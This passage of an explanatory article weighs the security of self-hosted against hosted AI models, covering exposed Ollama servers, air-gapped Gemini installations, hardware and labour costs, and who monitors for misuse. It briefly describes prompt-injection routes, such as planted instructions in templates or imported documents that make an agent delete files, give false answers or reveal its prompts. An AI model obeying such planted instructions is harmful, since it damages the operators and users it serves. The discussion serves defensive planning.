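A stranger can use an open server's computing power at the owner's expense. The template attack would be worse for a company with an agent. If Ollama's controls are open to the internet, an attacker can plant instructions directly, without luring anyone to a web page.

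### Gemini without a connection to Google

The strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are not available for download. But Google offers Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, a system of hardware and software installed on customers' own premises. One version of the system is designed to run with no connection to Google or the internet, which suits government agencies and others whose rules forbid outside connections.

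Google can't send security fixes to a machine it can't reach, so whoever operates the installation has to obtain each update, carry it in and install it. A newly published flaw therefore stays unpatched for longer than it would on Google's own servers, though an attacker would first need access to the machine.

The logs also stay inside, where the operator's administrators may be able to read them. Those administrators could work for the customer or for a contractor, so the contract should specify who employs them and what they can see.

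Monitoring for misuse also has to happen on the customer's premises, because Google's staff can't examine a suspicious conversation or compare it with traffic from other customers. A classifier running there could alert only the customer, who may be the one misusing the model.

Without an outside connection, an attacker loses the easiest way to steal data through an agent. A planted instruction in an imported document could still make the agent delete files or give a false answer, but it couldn't make the agent send anything to an outside server. This protection works only if the connection is actually absent, and Anthropic's accidental break-ins showed why the operator should test that.

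### Hardware, labour and weaker models

The memory a model needs sets a minimum for the cost of running it:

gigabytes for the weights = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 14 billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, takes 7 gigabytes of memory and fits on a good laptop. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, takes about 336 gigabytes at the same compression. That exceeds the 320 gigabytes on four H100 accelerators, even before counting the memory needed for the conversation. Most people who self-host choose a small model. In the SentinelLABS scans, the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72 percent of the compressed formats used four bits.

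Labour may cost more than hardware. If a small firm buys a workstation for $6,950 and uses it for three years, the hardware costs about $193 a month. Four hours of updates and checks each month, at $100 an hour, would cost $400, about twice as much. A server for 200 people would cost far more to buy, but the labour wouldn't grow in proportion, so self-hosting makes more sense for large organisations.

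The company also has to use a weaker model. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones, and models small enough for a laptop are further behind. This affects security as well as the quality of the work. In CAISI's July tests, even GLM-5.2, the most resistant open-weight model, gave way sooner than the closed American models, which had added safety systems. A company that self-hosts to keep its prompts private may therefore end up with an agent that is easier to trick into revealing them.

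### Who is better at guarding a server

The argument for self-hosting sensitive work is that no contract or privacy setting protects data as well as not sending it. Dragos planted secrets in its prompts and so found the three breaches that Moore reported. A customer could do the same, but would learn of a breach only after somebody had stolen a prompt. A host also attracts attackers because one break-in yields prompts from thousands of companies, while the bank's own server holds only the bank's prompts. In a draft on AI security policy, ekr (2026) calls local models "somewhat safer" for this reason, but warns that they may still behave maliciously if the developer was untrustworthy.

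Large hosts, however, employ people to watch their servers day and night and can patch all of them at once. They also look for abuse, so they may notice when somebody hijacks a customer's agent, whereas nobody outside is watching a self-hosted one. The exposed gateways and the NemoClaw flaw both came from simple configuration mistakes, which a specialist team is more likely to catch.

The scans don't prove that self-hosting is worse, because they found only servers that somebody had left reachable from the internet. A well-run server in a private network wouldn't appear in them. Hosting companies also vary in how careful they are. AWS, for example, has published far more evidence about its security than the small hosts on an inference marketplace have.

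For a firm with no security staff, a large host with zero data retention is probably the safer choice. The bank has such staff and could reasonably run an open-weight model on its own machines for material it can't let outsiders see, such as the files on a planned merger, provided the model handles that material well enough. The bank could use a hosted model for the rest.

If both kinds of work go through one gateway, though, a single wrong setting could send the merger files to an outside host. It would be safer to give the merger agent its own network, with a connection to the local model and no key for any other model.
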